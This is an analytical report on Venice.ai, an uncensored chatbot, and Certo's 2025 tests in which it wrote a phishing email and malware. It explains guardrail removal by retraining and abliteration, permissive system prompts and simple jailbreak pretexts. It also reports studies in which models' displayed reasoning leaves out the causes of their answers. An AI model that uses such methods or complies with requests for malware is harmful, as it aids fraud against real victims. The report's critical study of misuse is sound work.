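# Venice.ai and the 2025 reports of its use by criminals

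## How Venice.ai worked before the reports, 2023 to early 2025

Venice.ai is a commercial chatbot that answers questions, writes code and makes pictures, much as ChatGPT does, but it refuses few requests and its operator promises to keep no record of what users type. In May 2025 the phone-security company Certo Software reported that people on hacking forums were recommending Venice, and that in Certo's tests it wrote a phishing email (a message that impersonates a trusted sender to obtain money or passwords) and several pieces of malware. The report, Taylor's *Unleashed AI*, drew attention because anyone could open Venice on the ordinary web and the full version cost only $18 a month.

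### Open-weight models and their guardrails

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-4 and Claude private, so the public can use those models only through services that the developers permit. Meta and several other developers publish theirs. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on a home computer or a rented server, and alter it. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, hosted about 700,000 models by June 2024, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

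Guardrails are measures that make a chatbot decline harmful requests. A developer can train them into the model's weights, so that the model itself refuses to write a phishing email, for example. A developer can also run separate software that checks users' questions and the model's answers. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* explains that many of the most advanced chatbots have both.

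When somebody downloads the weights, the separate software stays on the developer's servers. The trained-in refusals come with the download, but the new owner can remove them. One method is to train the model further on examples with every refusal deleted. Another, abliteration, alters the weights to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies refusing. It needs no retraining, so it takes less computing power. Either method produces an uncensored model. Somebody who leaves the weights unchanged still writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and can use it to ask for fewer refusals.

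So whoever runs an open-weight model has final control over its guardrails, whatever its developer intended. Licences can forbid some uses, but they restrain people only weakly. Lin and colleagues traced the uncensored models behind a set of web applications and found that at least a quarter of those models were being used in breach of their licences.

None of this was secret or especially criminal. On 15 May 2023 Eric Hartford, who makes a family of uncensored models called Dolphin, published an essay defending the practice. Suzdaltsev, in *The Dark Side of AI*, quotes its central line: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Venice later commissioned a model from Hartford.

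### WormGPT and the market before Venice

Well before Venice existed, people wanted chatbots that would not refuse requests. Users began looking for wordings that would get past ChatGPT's guardrails as soon as OpenAI released it in late 2022, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*. WormGPT was the first famous product for these users. Its maker, who went by "Last", announced it on the underground site Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it that June, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025). It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had published two years earlier. Simonovich reports that WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation.

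WormGPT was a criminal chatbot that its maker advertised for "all sorts of illegal stuff". When the security firm SlashNext asked it for an email to trick an employee into paying a false invoice, SlashNext's analyst found the result persuasive and cunning. Rafael Morais, the 23-year-old Portuguese programmer behind the project, told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid. He also said that anyone who tested WormGPT would see no difference from any other uncensored AI, apart from its larger dataset.

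By that summer Morais was adding guardrails to WormGPT. He said that it now blocked requests about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child abuse material, ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking invoice fraud too. The service's Telegram channel protested that it was "uncensored, not blackhat" (a blackhat is a criminal hacker). It is doubtful how far the change went, because Krebs on Security noted that "Last" was still telling people on hacking forums that WormGPT would write malware that antivirus programs would miss. Krebs on Security published the article on 8 August 2023, and WormGPT's makers closed the service the same day, blaming the publicity.

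Other services filled the gap. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, drew on 25 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between April and October 2023. Evil-GPT cost $10 and WolfGPT $150, and both ran on uncensored models. Some services did cost hundreds or thousands of euros, as Taylor says Venice's predecessors did, but cheap ones were on sale in 2023, which weakens the contrast she draws with Venice.

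Reliability may have been the bigger difference. When Cisco Talos tried to get access to FraudGPT, another well-known name, the seller supplied a password that did not work and then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it. Other would-be customers reported the same treatment. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, credits WormGPT with establishing both the brand and the demand for this kind of product. The brand did last. Simonovich found two unrelated chatbots sold under the WormGPT name on another forum, one from October 2024 and one from February 2025. But the demand seems to be older than WormGPT, and 200 customers is weak evidence that it was large.

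### Launch, models and prices

Before it closed, WormGPT had started to advertise itself as an unrestricted, "privacy focused" alternative to ChatGPT. Venice offered the same two qualities to the general public, without marketing itself to criminals.

Erik Voorhees, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched Venice on 10 May 2024. He was its chief executive and only investor, and it had six employees, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024). He made a political case for it, objecting to what he saw as paternalistic censorship in the leading chatbots. Axios reported that Venice ran at launch on an open model from a developer called Nous, but did not name the model. Lin and colleagues judged one Nous model, Nous-Capybara, to be probably uncensored because its training data had deliberately left out the material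 that teaches a model to refuse. It is unknown whether Venice used that model.

A year later Venice offered more models and changed them often. In the first week of April 2025 it made Mistral 24B, from the French company Mistral, the default for everyone and moved Meta's Llama 70B to the paid plan, according to its *Change Log* (2025). At the start of May it cut the list to five choices, called Venice Uncensored, Reasoning, Small, Medium and Large, according to that week's *Change Log* (2025). The Large model was at first Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Venice dropped it within days, writing in the next *Change Log* (2025) that "Zuck failed us on this one", and replaced it with Qwen3 235B from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also planned to remove DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at the end of the month. These changes came in the weeks around Certo's report, which Infosecurity Magazine's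 *Uncensored AI Tool Raises Cybersecurity Alarms* (2025) covered on 20 May, so a result from "Venice.ai" in that period could have come from any of several quite different models.

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, reports that Venice commissioned Venice Uncensored from the creator of the Dolphin family of models, who altered a Mistral model by training it further and editing its weights directly. Dolphin described the aim as "creating the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B", and announced the result as the new default for all Venice users. In July 2025 OpenRouter, a partner company, put the model's refusal rate at 2.2%, against 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. OpenRouter's announcement, *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), was promotional and did not include the questions used in the test. The figures are decent evidence that the model refused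 far less than the others, but they show little about how it handled requests for malware.

A limited version of Venice was free. The Pro plan offered unlimited prompts and the stronger models for $18 a month or, as *Venice AI* reported in February 2025, $149 a year. Developers could connect their own software to Venice, and from early 2025 they could get this access by holding VVV, a cryptocurrency Venice had issued. A holder who committed 1% of the tokens received 1% of the capacity.

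GeekWire reported in early 2025 that Venice had about 20 employees and more than 850,000 registered users, more than 50,000 of whom were active on a given day. WormGPT had reached about 200 customers, but the two user counts are not directly comparable because Venice's includes everyone who signed up for any reason. Venice does not keep conversations, so it cannot sort its users by purpose.

### What happened to a request

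A Venice user's question travelled over an encrypted connection from the browser to Venice's proxy, a relay server. The proxy forwarded the text, without the user's identity, to a remote computer with a GPU, the type of processor on which large models run. Accounts differ on whose computer it was. Voorhees spoke of decentralised computing resources, while GeekWire wrote that Venice managed its own infrastructure. The model processed the text there in readable form, and the answer returned by the same route. The browser then saved the exchange on the user's device. The company said its servers stored neither the question nor the answer, a promise known in the industry as zero data retention.

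Venice and the GPU operators therefore had different information about users. According to NEAR AI, a company that later supplied Venice with encrypted processing, the standard arrangement meant that whoever operated the GPU could in principle read a conversation but did not learn who was having it. Users who typed their name or address into a question still revealed their identity. Voorhees told Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*, that Venice knew a user's email and internet address but not the content of conversations. The company's later documentation, *Privacy*, lists more data that it may process, including the time of each request, the chosen model and the amount of text. Venice could therefore know when an account had sent a long question without having a copy of it.

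Users had to trust Venice's promise about what it did with their text as it passed through the proxy, because they had no way to check. Venice describes a later, optional mode in which the proxy relays only scrambled text, which implies that Venice could have read the text in the ordinary mode.

Venice was a hosted service, and only the saved conversations were kept on the user's device. Some accounts get this badly wrong. CDML's *AI Without Guardrails*, a warning to small businesses from an IT services firm, states that Venice "runs entirely on the user's local machine". The same article names DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 as Venice's models, in versions with 671 billion and 405 billion parameters, which no ordinary laptop could run. The mistake is easy to make, because people do run smaller uncensored models at home and Venice talked so much about keeping data on the user's device. But it hides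 the fact that matters most for misuse, which is that Venice had an operator that chose the models, wrote the default instructions and could have added a filter. When a model runs on somebody's own computer, no outsider can refuse a request.

### Why Venice refused so little

Venice's low rate of refusal had three separate causes, which press coverage tended to conflate. CPO Magazine's *Black Hat Hackers Have Their First “Brand Name” AI Chatbot in Venice.ai*, for instance, attributed it to jailbroken versions of leading commercial models. Venice did not need jailbreaks, which are tricks used on models that someone else controls, because it ran open-weight models.

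Venice first chose which models to offer. Voorhees told Chris that the company would "stress-test for censorship" before adding a model, and that it had rejected some for that reason. For Venice Uncensored, the company had the refusals removed. The models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek probably had some refusals, since developers of that size normally train them in. Users could choose among the models Venice offered, and the paid plan included more of them.

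Venice also gave its models a system prompt. Jesse Proudman, Venice's chief technology officer, told GeekWire that it instructed models to "speak freely and reduce concerns about offending people". His description is mild and concerns offence rather than crime, but a system prompt can greatly change what a model will do. One of the later WormGPTs that Simonovich examined was Grok, the commercial model of Elon Musk's company xAI, with a system prompt instructing it to ignore its guardrails, and it wrote phishing emails. Venice could revise its own prompt at any time, and did so in the second week of May 2025, though the announced purpose was only to stop models from talking about Venice unasked. Users could also edit the system prompt, making it more permissive or stricter than Venice's version. An advertisement quoted by Taylor promoted the ability to edit the prompt as a selling point.

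Venice also lacked the software that mainstream chatbots use to check text as it passes through. OpenRouter advertised Venice Uncensored as having no filtering on the server. GeekWire mentioned "some safety mechanisms" against abuse and illegal activity but did not describe them.

Venice also had a setting called Safe Mode, or Safe Venice, which paying users could switch off. According to the *Change Log* (2025), it hid adult characters (ready-made chatbot personalities) and screened adult content in image generation. Venice gave this description in February 2025, when it let Pro users lock the setting with a PIN as a parental control. Taylor presents Safe Mode as the last of the filters, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that $18 bought the removal of a block on malware. But the setting apparently didn't cover text, since a proposal on the company's feedback site, *Expanding "Safe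 Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs*, was to extend it to text. Venice left the proposal in its backlog. One user objected at the time that filtering text would mean reading every prompt and so break the promise of privacy. That doesn't quite follow, because software can check a message without keeping a copy.

On this evidence, switching Safe Mode off would not have affected a request for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. The subscription did change which models a user could choose and how many questions they could ask. Neither plan had a setting that let users screen text for crime.

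## The Certo report of May 2025 and what its evidence shows

The forum posts in Certo's report are evidence of interest in Venice, and its four tests are evidence of what the chatbot would write. Taylor reported no case of anyone using it to commit a crime, and much of the later coverage did not mention this.

### The forum posts

Taylor quotes only fragments of the posts. Users promoted Venice as a "private and uncensored AI", and one shared a link to the site with the words "Venice doesn't spy on you… doesn't censor AI responses". In the same sentence as the first fragment, Taylor calls Venice "ideal for illicit uses" in her own words. The quoted fragments don't mention crime, and they closely follow Venice's marketing, which by her account promised not to spy on users or censor them. The people posting may have been criminals who had tried the service, privacy enthusiasts, or people repeating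 a slogan.

She does not name the forums, date the posts or count them. This weakens her claim that Venice was "gaining traction", because showing a trend requires counts from at least two dates. The outside experts she quotes don't supply that evidence, since both are talking about AI in general. Katalin Parti, a cybercrime researcher at Virginia Tech, warns that accessible AI tools will help amateur scammers, and the FBI agent Robert Tripp's remark comes from an alert issued in 2024.

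So at least a few people recommended Venice in places where criminals gather. Some of their readers probably tried it, but it is unknown how many did or what they used it for.

### The four tests

Certo first asked Venice.ai for a convincing phishing email. Within seconds it produced a draft of a fake bank alert, in correct English and with the usual formatting. A criminal would only have had to add a link. Taylor thought the email "could fool even cautious users", but she does not report sending it to anyone.

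The other three requests were for malware. When Certo asked for a simple Windows 11 keylogger, Venice returned complete code and advice on making the program harder to notice. When Certo asked for ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, Venice added a warning about using the code ethically but still wrote the program, including a ransom note, on the first attempt. Certo also asked for an Android app that would secretly switch on a phone's microphone and send the sound to a remote server, and Venice produced several files that made up most of the app.

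The spyware test became the best known of the four because the model displayed its reasoning before it answered. According to Taylor, the reasoning described the request as illegal and unethical but concluded that the model's instructions required it to comply. It cited an instruction to answer any query "even if it's offensive or harmful".

Taylor is inconsistent about how good the code was. She writes that Venice gave "functional code in each case", but she also describes the ransomware as a blueprint that needed "a few tweaks" and the spyware as "near-complete". The difference matters for her argument because her main worry is the unskilled criminal, who is least able to finish a nearly complete program.

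### What Certo left out

Taylor does not give the number of prompts Certo tried. She writes that Venice produced the ransomware on the first attempt, but she does not say how many attempts the other requests took or whether Venice refused any requests she did not write about.

She also does not name the model. The spyware answer probably came from DeepSeek R1 or an option called Reasoning, both on Venice's list that month, because it displayed its reasoning and only some models do that. If so, the most alarming result in the report may not have come from Venice Uncensored, the model whose refusals Venice had paid to have removed. The other three answers may have come from yet another model.

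The settings are unknown too. Taylor does not say whether Certo edited the system prompt, as users could, before running the tests.

She also does not report that anyone ran the code. An expert can tell from reading a program that it is meant to record keystrokes, and Certo's staff should be good judges of spyware. But code that looks right can fail when run, and ordinary security software might catch a program that works. Certo was unusually well placed to check. According to its *Our story*, the company launched a spyware detector for iPhones in 2015, still calls it the flagship product, and added an Android version in 2020. It could have installed the app Venice generated on a spare phone and scanned it.

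The article advertised Certo's own product, saying that Venice makes malicious apps easy to build and that "Certo makes it easy to detect them". Certo therefore had a commercial reason to make AI-written phone spyware look both dangerous and detectable, and it published no test of the detection. That motive is a reason to want the missing details, though it doesn't make the results false.

The report's largest omission is a comparison with mainstream chatbots. Taylor predicts that the result of sending the spyware request to ChatGPT or another mainstream chatbot "would be a firm refusal", but she does not report giving ChatGPT any of the four requests.

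One success is enough to prove that Venice could write a phishing email or a rough piece of ransomware, and the reported successes are easy to believe because Venice advertised its lack of censorship. To show how reliably Venice did so, or how much more it helped than its competitors, Certo would have needed to count its attempts and run the same prompts on those competitors.

### What displayed reasoning can prove

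Taylor treats the spyware model's reasoning as a view of its "internal logic and rule system", and concludes that Venice is engineered "to prioritize obedience over ethics". But a reasoning model generates its displayed reasoning the same way it generates its answer, one fragment of a word at a time, and the resulting text is not a log of the computation or a copy of the system prompt. Taylor's conclusion follows only if the instruction existed, Venice wrote it, and it was the reason the model complied.

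A model asked for its system prompt can make up instructions. *Just Ask* (2026), a paper on extracting system prompts by questioning models, checked its result for Grok against the official copy published by Grok's maker, xAI. Taylor does not report seeing an official copy of Venice's prompt.

A real instruction may also come from someone other than the company. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes how Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, told the DeepSeek chatbot that its safety filters were off and that it should not refuse any request. He then asked for an email urging older people to send money. DeepSeek's displayed reasoning first rejected the idea, then went back and forth before citing the instruction not to refuse and ending with "So we must generate something." Anyone who saw only that passage could easily have concluded that DeepSeek's makers had forbidden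 it to refuse, when the instruction had come from Heiding.

Independent evidence supports the gist of what Taylor inferred about Venice. *Introduction*, a page in Venice's developer documentation, describes default system prompts "designed to ensure uncensored and natural model responses". A commenter called Jack, a name that also appears on Venice's help pages, posted in the feedback thread *More consistant System Prompt Influence* on 24 March 2025, two months before Certo's report. He wrote that "we" had changed the system prompts "to address reported censorship on Mistral and Qwen models". Venice therefore very probably instructed its models to refuse less, but neither source confirms the words "even if it's offensive or harmful".

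Users' accounts of the hidden instructions conflict. In a complaint on the same feedback site, *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*, an anonymous user asserted that Venice's system message included an instruction for models to deny requests involving violence. This is weak evidence because the user gave no copy of the message, but it is a reason not to rely on any one person's reading of a prompt that Venice had not published.

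*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often a model's displayed reasoning acknowledges what caused its answer. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, he checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. DeepSeek-R1, which was on Venice's list of models in May 2025, acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of such cases, so about a quarter of the time its reasoning left out something that had changed its answer.

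Young measured omissions rather than invented reasons, and his exam questions differ greatly from requests for spyware. Still, his result is a reason not to treat a model's displayed reasoning as a full account of why it did something. The model in Certo's test may have written the code because of the instruction, or it might have done so without it. Sending the same request several times with Venice's system prompt and several times without it would test this directly, but Taylor reports no such comparison. Venice's documentation now describes a developer setting that removes the default prompt.

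### Would mainstream chatbots have refused?

A Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2025) republished on 15 September, tested part of the contrast that Taylor had assumed. Reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all six complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext, such as claiming the email was for research or a novel. ChatGPT, then running the new GPT-5, refused one request but produced three emails when the tester added "Please help."

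The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email persuading older people to hand over their life savings, but wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. Claude and Gemini did better on some requests, consistently refusing to write the life-savings email even when the reporter claimed to be writing a novel.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested how readily six models would help with phishing. They sent each model 40 prompts, ten in each of four styles: open requests for phishing, false claims of academic authority, requests that did not mention any crime, and announcements that the safety filters were off. Another model judged the 240 answers. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least one style of prompt at least 70% of the time. The four included Meta's Llama 4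 Maverick, which Venice had briefly offered as its Large model in May 2025. Venice's compliance with phishing requests could therefore have come partly from the models it downloaded, regardless of what it added in its system prompt.

Reuters and Heiding, unlike Certo, also tested their emails on people. They recruited 108 volunteers for a behavioural study about emails, through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Reporters generated several dozen messages and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, leaving out Gemini because the pool of volunteers was small. Each volunteer received one to three emails. Every email had its own link, and anyone who clicked it landed on a page explaining the study.

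Twelve of the 108 people clicked, or 11%. Heiding and Lermen give these figures by chatbot:

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

The email counts add up to 269, but the same paper gives a total of 268. Reuters warned against using the results to rank the chatbots, since the study was not designed for that and the numbers are tiny.

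Heiding and Lermen call the twelve "compromised", but they only clicked a link, and nobody handed over money or bank details. Reuters set the 11% figure beside one from the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients found that 5.8% of the test scam emails they sent to employees succeeded. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, whereas the 11% is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. The older volunteers clicked links in about 4.5% of the emails, slightly below Proofpoint's rate. The two groups are too different for a close comparison. The researchers probably raised the rate by picking the best emails and probably lowered it by telling people that they were in a study about emails. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison, but it does show that emails from ordinary chatbots can get some older people to click.

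This damages Taylor's contrast, at least on phishing. She wrote that filters on mainstream platforms prevent their models from producing it, but every mainstream chatbot Reuters tried produced it. Venice probably saved users the trouble of inventing a pretext and trying again, though neither Reuters nor Heiding and Lermen tested it. That saving seems small for someone already willing to commit fraud. The contrast may well be larger for malware, but Reuters did not ask for any, so Taylor's prediction about the spyware request remains untested.

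Unlike Certo, Reuters also had testimony from people who had worked inside criminal operations. Three former forced labourers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia said they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write replies to victims. One of them, a 26-year-old Kenyan named Duncan Okindo, called ChatGPT "the most-used AI tool to help scammers do their thing". Three witnesses cannot establish which tool is the most used, but their accounts of using ChatGPT are much better evidence of criminal use than a forum recommendation.

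### How the press retold it

Infosecurity Magazine covered the report on 20 May 2025. It hedged in places, writing that Venice was "reportedly" proving attractive to cybercriminals. But it also wrote that Certo had obtained "fully functional ransomware", which goes further than Taylor's description of a blueprint that needed tweaks, though her looser phrase about functional code may have led to that wording. The magazine also conflated the tests by describing the model reasoning through an illegal request and then listing the keylogger, the ransomware and the spyware as the output. Taylor had reported that reasoning only for the spyware.

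Three days later the security site GBHackers published a version that, as summarised by Ground News (2025), listed DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as models on Venice that ran without content moderation. Taylor never named the models Certo had tested, so a reader could easily assume they were these. Stable Diffusion could not have written any of the malware, because it generates images.

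Claims about safeguards were exaggerated the most. Taylor's article first says that Venice "removes most built-in safeguards", but later describes it as having "no ethical guardrails", so the exaggeration began with her. iHLS's *Cybercriminals’ New Favorite AI Tool* says that Venice runs on models "with all safety barriers deliberately removed". Venice's own help pages contradict this. In *Why am I receiving biased responses?*, Jack explains that Venice adds no restrictions "beyond what's inherent in the base models" and advises users on what to do when a model refuses, which would be unnecessary if every barrier had been removed. The iHLS headline also calls Venice a favourite among criminals on the basis of a few forum recommendations, although Certo had offered no comparison with any other tool.

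KnowBe4's *New Unrestricted AI Tool Can Assist in Cybercrime* (3 June 2025) stayed closer to the original because it mostly quoted it. Taylor had discussed four responses, including regulation and better detection. KnowBe4, which sells security training to companies, repeated only the one about educating users and followed it with an advertisement for its training.

CPO Magazine exaggerated the story but also added the most useful caution. It wrote that Venice had "no guardrails or security restrictions in place", then that the free version kept some. It also said that Venice gave only limited help, "far from automating every step of an attack or generating novel and creative malware", and that malware from chatbots was still rudimentary. It attributed the point about limited help to testing by unnamed security researchers, and Taylor's article contains no such statement. The point is still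 a fair reading of what Certo described, which was short programs of familiar types. CPO Magazine saw the danger as more attackers potentially becoming basically competent, which is more plausible than a new class of attack.

None of these outlets described a test of its own. They all repeated Certo's evidence of four requests and a handful of forum posts, so a reader who saw all the coverage in May and June 2025 might have wrongly thought that several organisations had confirmed the problem.

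### How far the evidence goes

Certo showed that Venice would write a phishing email and code for three kinds of malware when asked, and that someone on a hacking forum was recommending it. Venice had little reason to dispute the first point, since its readiness to answer was its selling point.

Venice's system prompt plausibly helped to produce the spyware answer, because the company said it wrote its prompts to reduce refusals. A beginner could also plausibly get further with Venice than without it, but the quality of the code is in doubt. Certo could have resolved much of that doubt by running the code.

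Certo's evidence does not support the claims that Venice had no safeguards at all or that criminals preferred it to other tools. The Reuters tests contradict the claim that mainstream chatbots would firmly refuse to write phishing emails. Certo also did not identify an attack or a victim. A year later, The Register reported a specific case of a fraudster using Venice (reposted by Blizine, 2026), but nobody writing in May 2025 could have known of it.

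## How the company has answered concerns about misuse, 2024 to 2026

No public reply from Venice or Voorhees to Certo's report has been found. Taylor's article includes no comment from the company and no mention of a request for one, and CPO Magazine's coverage has no comment either. Venice's executives have discussed misuse in general terms several times, and they made most of their arguments in the year before Certo published its report.

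### Voorhees's case against refusals

Voorhees set out his position in an essay when Venice launched in May 2024. According to Axios (2024), he compared separating the state from artificial intelligence to separating church and state. He explained the comparison to Chris in April 2025, a few weeks before the Certo story. He said that societies had separated religion from government, and that cryptographers and Bitcoin's pioneers had then tried to separate language and money from it. He thought machine intelligence should be next, because no group should have a monopoly on it.

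GeekWire quotes Voorhees as also writing in the essay that people's thoughts are not Venice's business to censor, and that the same therefore goes for "the thoughts you develop with the help of a machine mind". He later told Chris that an exchange with a machine cannot be unethical, however distasteful, "because there is no victim". A criminal might go on to use the text to hurt someone, but Voorhees considered that no better a reason to restrict a chatbot than to restrict a pencil. He said "we don't care to address" people who worry about safety at the expense of free speech.

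Voorhees's comparison with church and state gives governments a reason to leave chatbots alone, but it doesn't apply to a private company that declines to write ransomware. He spoke of "central powers" in general, so he would probably answer that a few large companies can control thought as well as a government can. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so that kind of monopoly seems a long way off.

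The pencil is a worse comparison because it adds nothing to what its owner knows. A person who can't program can't write a keylogger with a pencil, but Venice gave Certo the complete code for a keylogger on request. Voorhees has also talked about Venice as though it were a search engine. *Welcome to Venice AI!* (Çıtak, 2024) quotes him as saying "We don't know what you're going to search for, or use it for", and adding that the company didn't really care. But a search engine finds pages that somebody has already written, and the user still has to understand and adapt them. A chatbot writes the program to order, and a user who gets an error can paste it back in and ask for a correction.

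Voorhees could have made a better defence. Experienced criminals can already get malware elsewhere, and Reuters found that mainstream chatbots would write phishing emails after a little persuasion, so Venice may add little to what criminals can do. Refusals also obstruct people with lawful purposes, such as a teacher who wants a harmless piece of ransomware to show a security class. How far these points excuse Venice depends on how much it helps criminals and how many lawful users a filter would obstruct. Voorhees instead told Chris that the existence of such technology is "categorically virtuous", a claim that leaves no room for weighing its harms against its benefits.

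### The case for keeping no conversations

Venice's other argument is about privacy. On the podcast Unchained in May 2024, Voorhees and the company's chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor, said that the histories kept by other chatbots were honeypots for hackers. Proudman, the chief technology officer, expanded on this argument in SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). He said that people now ask chatbots about their health, legal troubles and relationships, and that it takes only "one breach, one disgruntled employee", a subpoena or a change in government policy to expose it all.

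Privacy is the stronger half of the company's case, because a company with no stored conversations has none to lose to a hacker or hand to a court. But the argument does not justify the lack of guardrails, because Venice could check each message as it arrived, refuse to write malware and still keep no copy. Deleting everything also has a drawback that Proudman did not mention. A court order in a fraud case would get no conversations from Venice's servers, and neither would an order from a government hunting for dissidents.

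### Which safeguards Venice has specified

GeekWire mentioned "safety mechanisms" in early 2025 but gave no details. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that the company "concedes that its lighter guardrails invite misuse questions" and builds in some safeguards against illegal activity, but SiliconANGLE did not identify them either. The concession is milder in tone than Voorhees's remarks to Chris, although the wording is the reporter's and the company may have said something weaker.

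The controls Venice has described have little to do with crime. Safe Mode dealt with adult content. In August 2025, free users could send up to 25 text prompts a day, according to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, but one prompt is enough to produce a phishing email. Venice also lets users choose among models with different levels of moderation.

Venice's documentation comes closest to describing enforcement. *Privacy* lists "abuse prevention" among the reasons Venice may process metadata (information about a request other than its text). The page does not define abuse or explain what happens to accounts used for it. Venice may well block accounts that flood its servers with requests, but it is unknown whether it has ever closed one over phishing or malware.

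A company has some reason not to describe its filters in detail, since that would help people evade them. Venice could still name the kinds of requests it blocks, or publish the number of accounts it closes, without making evasion much easier.

### The four privacy modes

Venice has made its privacy promise much more specific since Certo's report. Its documentation now describes four privacy modes, and the model the user picks determines which one applies. The two strongest use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed section of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot read. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the code running inside, which a user's software can check before sending anything. NEAR AI announced on 19 March 2026 that it was supplying Venice with this kind of processing.

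| Mode | What passes through Venice's proxy | Who can read the prompt while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Readable text | The outside company that provides the model, which does not learn the user's Venice identity |
| Private | Readable text | The operator of the GPU, under a contract not to keep it |
| TEE | Readable text | Nobody outside the sealed section |
| End-to-end encrypted | Scrambled text | Nobody outside the sealed section |

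NEAR AI claims in its announcement that neither the GPU provider, Venice nor NEAR AI itself can see the data. For Venice, that seems to be true only in the end-to-end encrypted mode, because the documentation says that users of the plain TEE mode can send their prompts as readable text. End-to-end encryption disables web search, memory and some other tools. The Block reports in *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) that Venice offers it only to paying users and for certain models.

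Doubts remain about the companies that run sealed hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE services. Miller notes that such services carry 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in three is a strikingly high share, but three companies are a tiny sample. Venice was not among the three that Miller names.

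### What Venice could learn about a criminal

In all four modes, Venice may have metadata showing which account or cryptocurrency wallet sent a prompt, when it was sent, and how long the prompt and answer were. If police suspected that someone had used Venice to write a phishing email, the company could not tell them whether the answer contained one.

Investigators would often have less information to work with. In August 2025 the free version, which included Venice Uncensored, required no account or email address. Venice might have only an internet address for those users, and a VPN can hide that. Paying customers leave more records, though not necessarily with Venice. Çıtak reported in 2024 that Stripe, which handled card payments, did not share customers' identities with Venice, though investigators could presumably ask Stripe for them.

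Venice saves conversations in the user's browser, so the best evidence may be on the suspect's own computer. Police who seize it might find the conversations if the user hasn't deleted them and the police can get past the encryption, but this only helps once they have a suspect. Venice cannot search old conversations for the text of a phishing email that a victim has reported, or check an account's history to see whether one bad request was part of a pattern.

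In the three modes where readable text passes through the proxy, Venice could run a filter there to block requests as they arrive, then delete the text. With end-to-end encryption, any filter would have to run on the user's device or inside the sealed section, unless Venice relied on the model itself to refuse. So for models that offer end-to-end encryption, Venice has given up a means of control that it had in May 2025, whether or not it was using a filter then.

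Anonymous mode offers the least privacy and may leave the most evidence for investigators. The outside company receives the readable prompt and may keep a copy, while Venice knows which account was active at the time. The two companies could in principle match their records by time and length.

### Venice Uncensored and the 2.2% figure

Venice has also kept developing its own uncensored model. Dolphin, which made Venice Uncensored for the company, says that whoever runs the model should decide its rules, because the big developers apply one set of rules to every customer. That is a reasonable complaint from a business whose chatbot refuses harmless questions, but it is less persuasive as a defence of Venice, which offered the model to the general public.

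OpenRouter advertised a 2.2% refusal rate for the model but did not say who had measured it. The number seems to come from Venice's advertising, because *Venice, Wyoming*, a post on the personal blog Ludditus, quotes a description of the model in which Venice boasts of a "remarkably low 2.20% censorship refusal rate".

The 2.2% refusal rate for Venice Uncensored, and OpenRouter's 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, would fit a test of 45 prompts in which the models refused 1, 32 and 29 respectively. Some larger totals also fit, so 45 is a guess. If the guess is right, the 2.2% is a single refusal, and a slightly different list of prompts could have doubled the rate or brought it to zero. The word "censorship" is also vague, and a list full of political jokes and erotic fiction would show little about malware. OpenRouter did not give the version of Claude, although versions can differ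 a lot in what they refuse.

Someone outside the company reported a higher refusal rate. In November 2025 a user called askalgore published *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025), a further altered version of the model. Its description lists 10 refusals in 100 prompts for Venice's original and 6 for the new version. The comparison favors askalgore's own version, and the description does not explain the test. Still, 10% would be several times the advertised rate but far below the rates given for Claude and GPT-4o-mini, so the broad claim that the model seldom refuses seems right.

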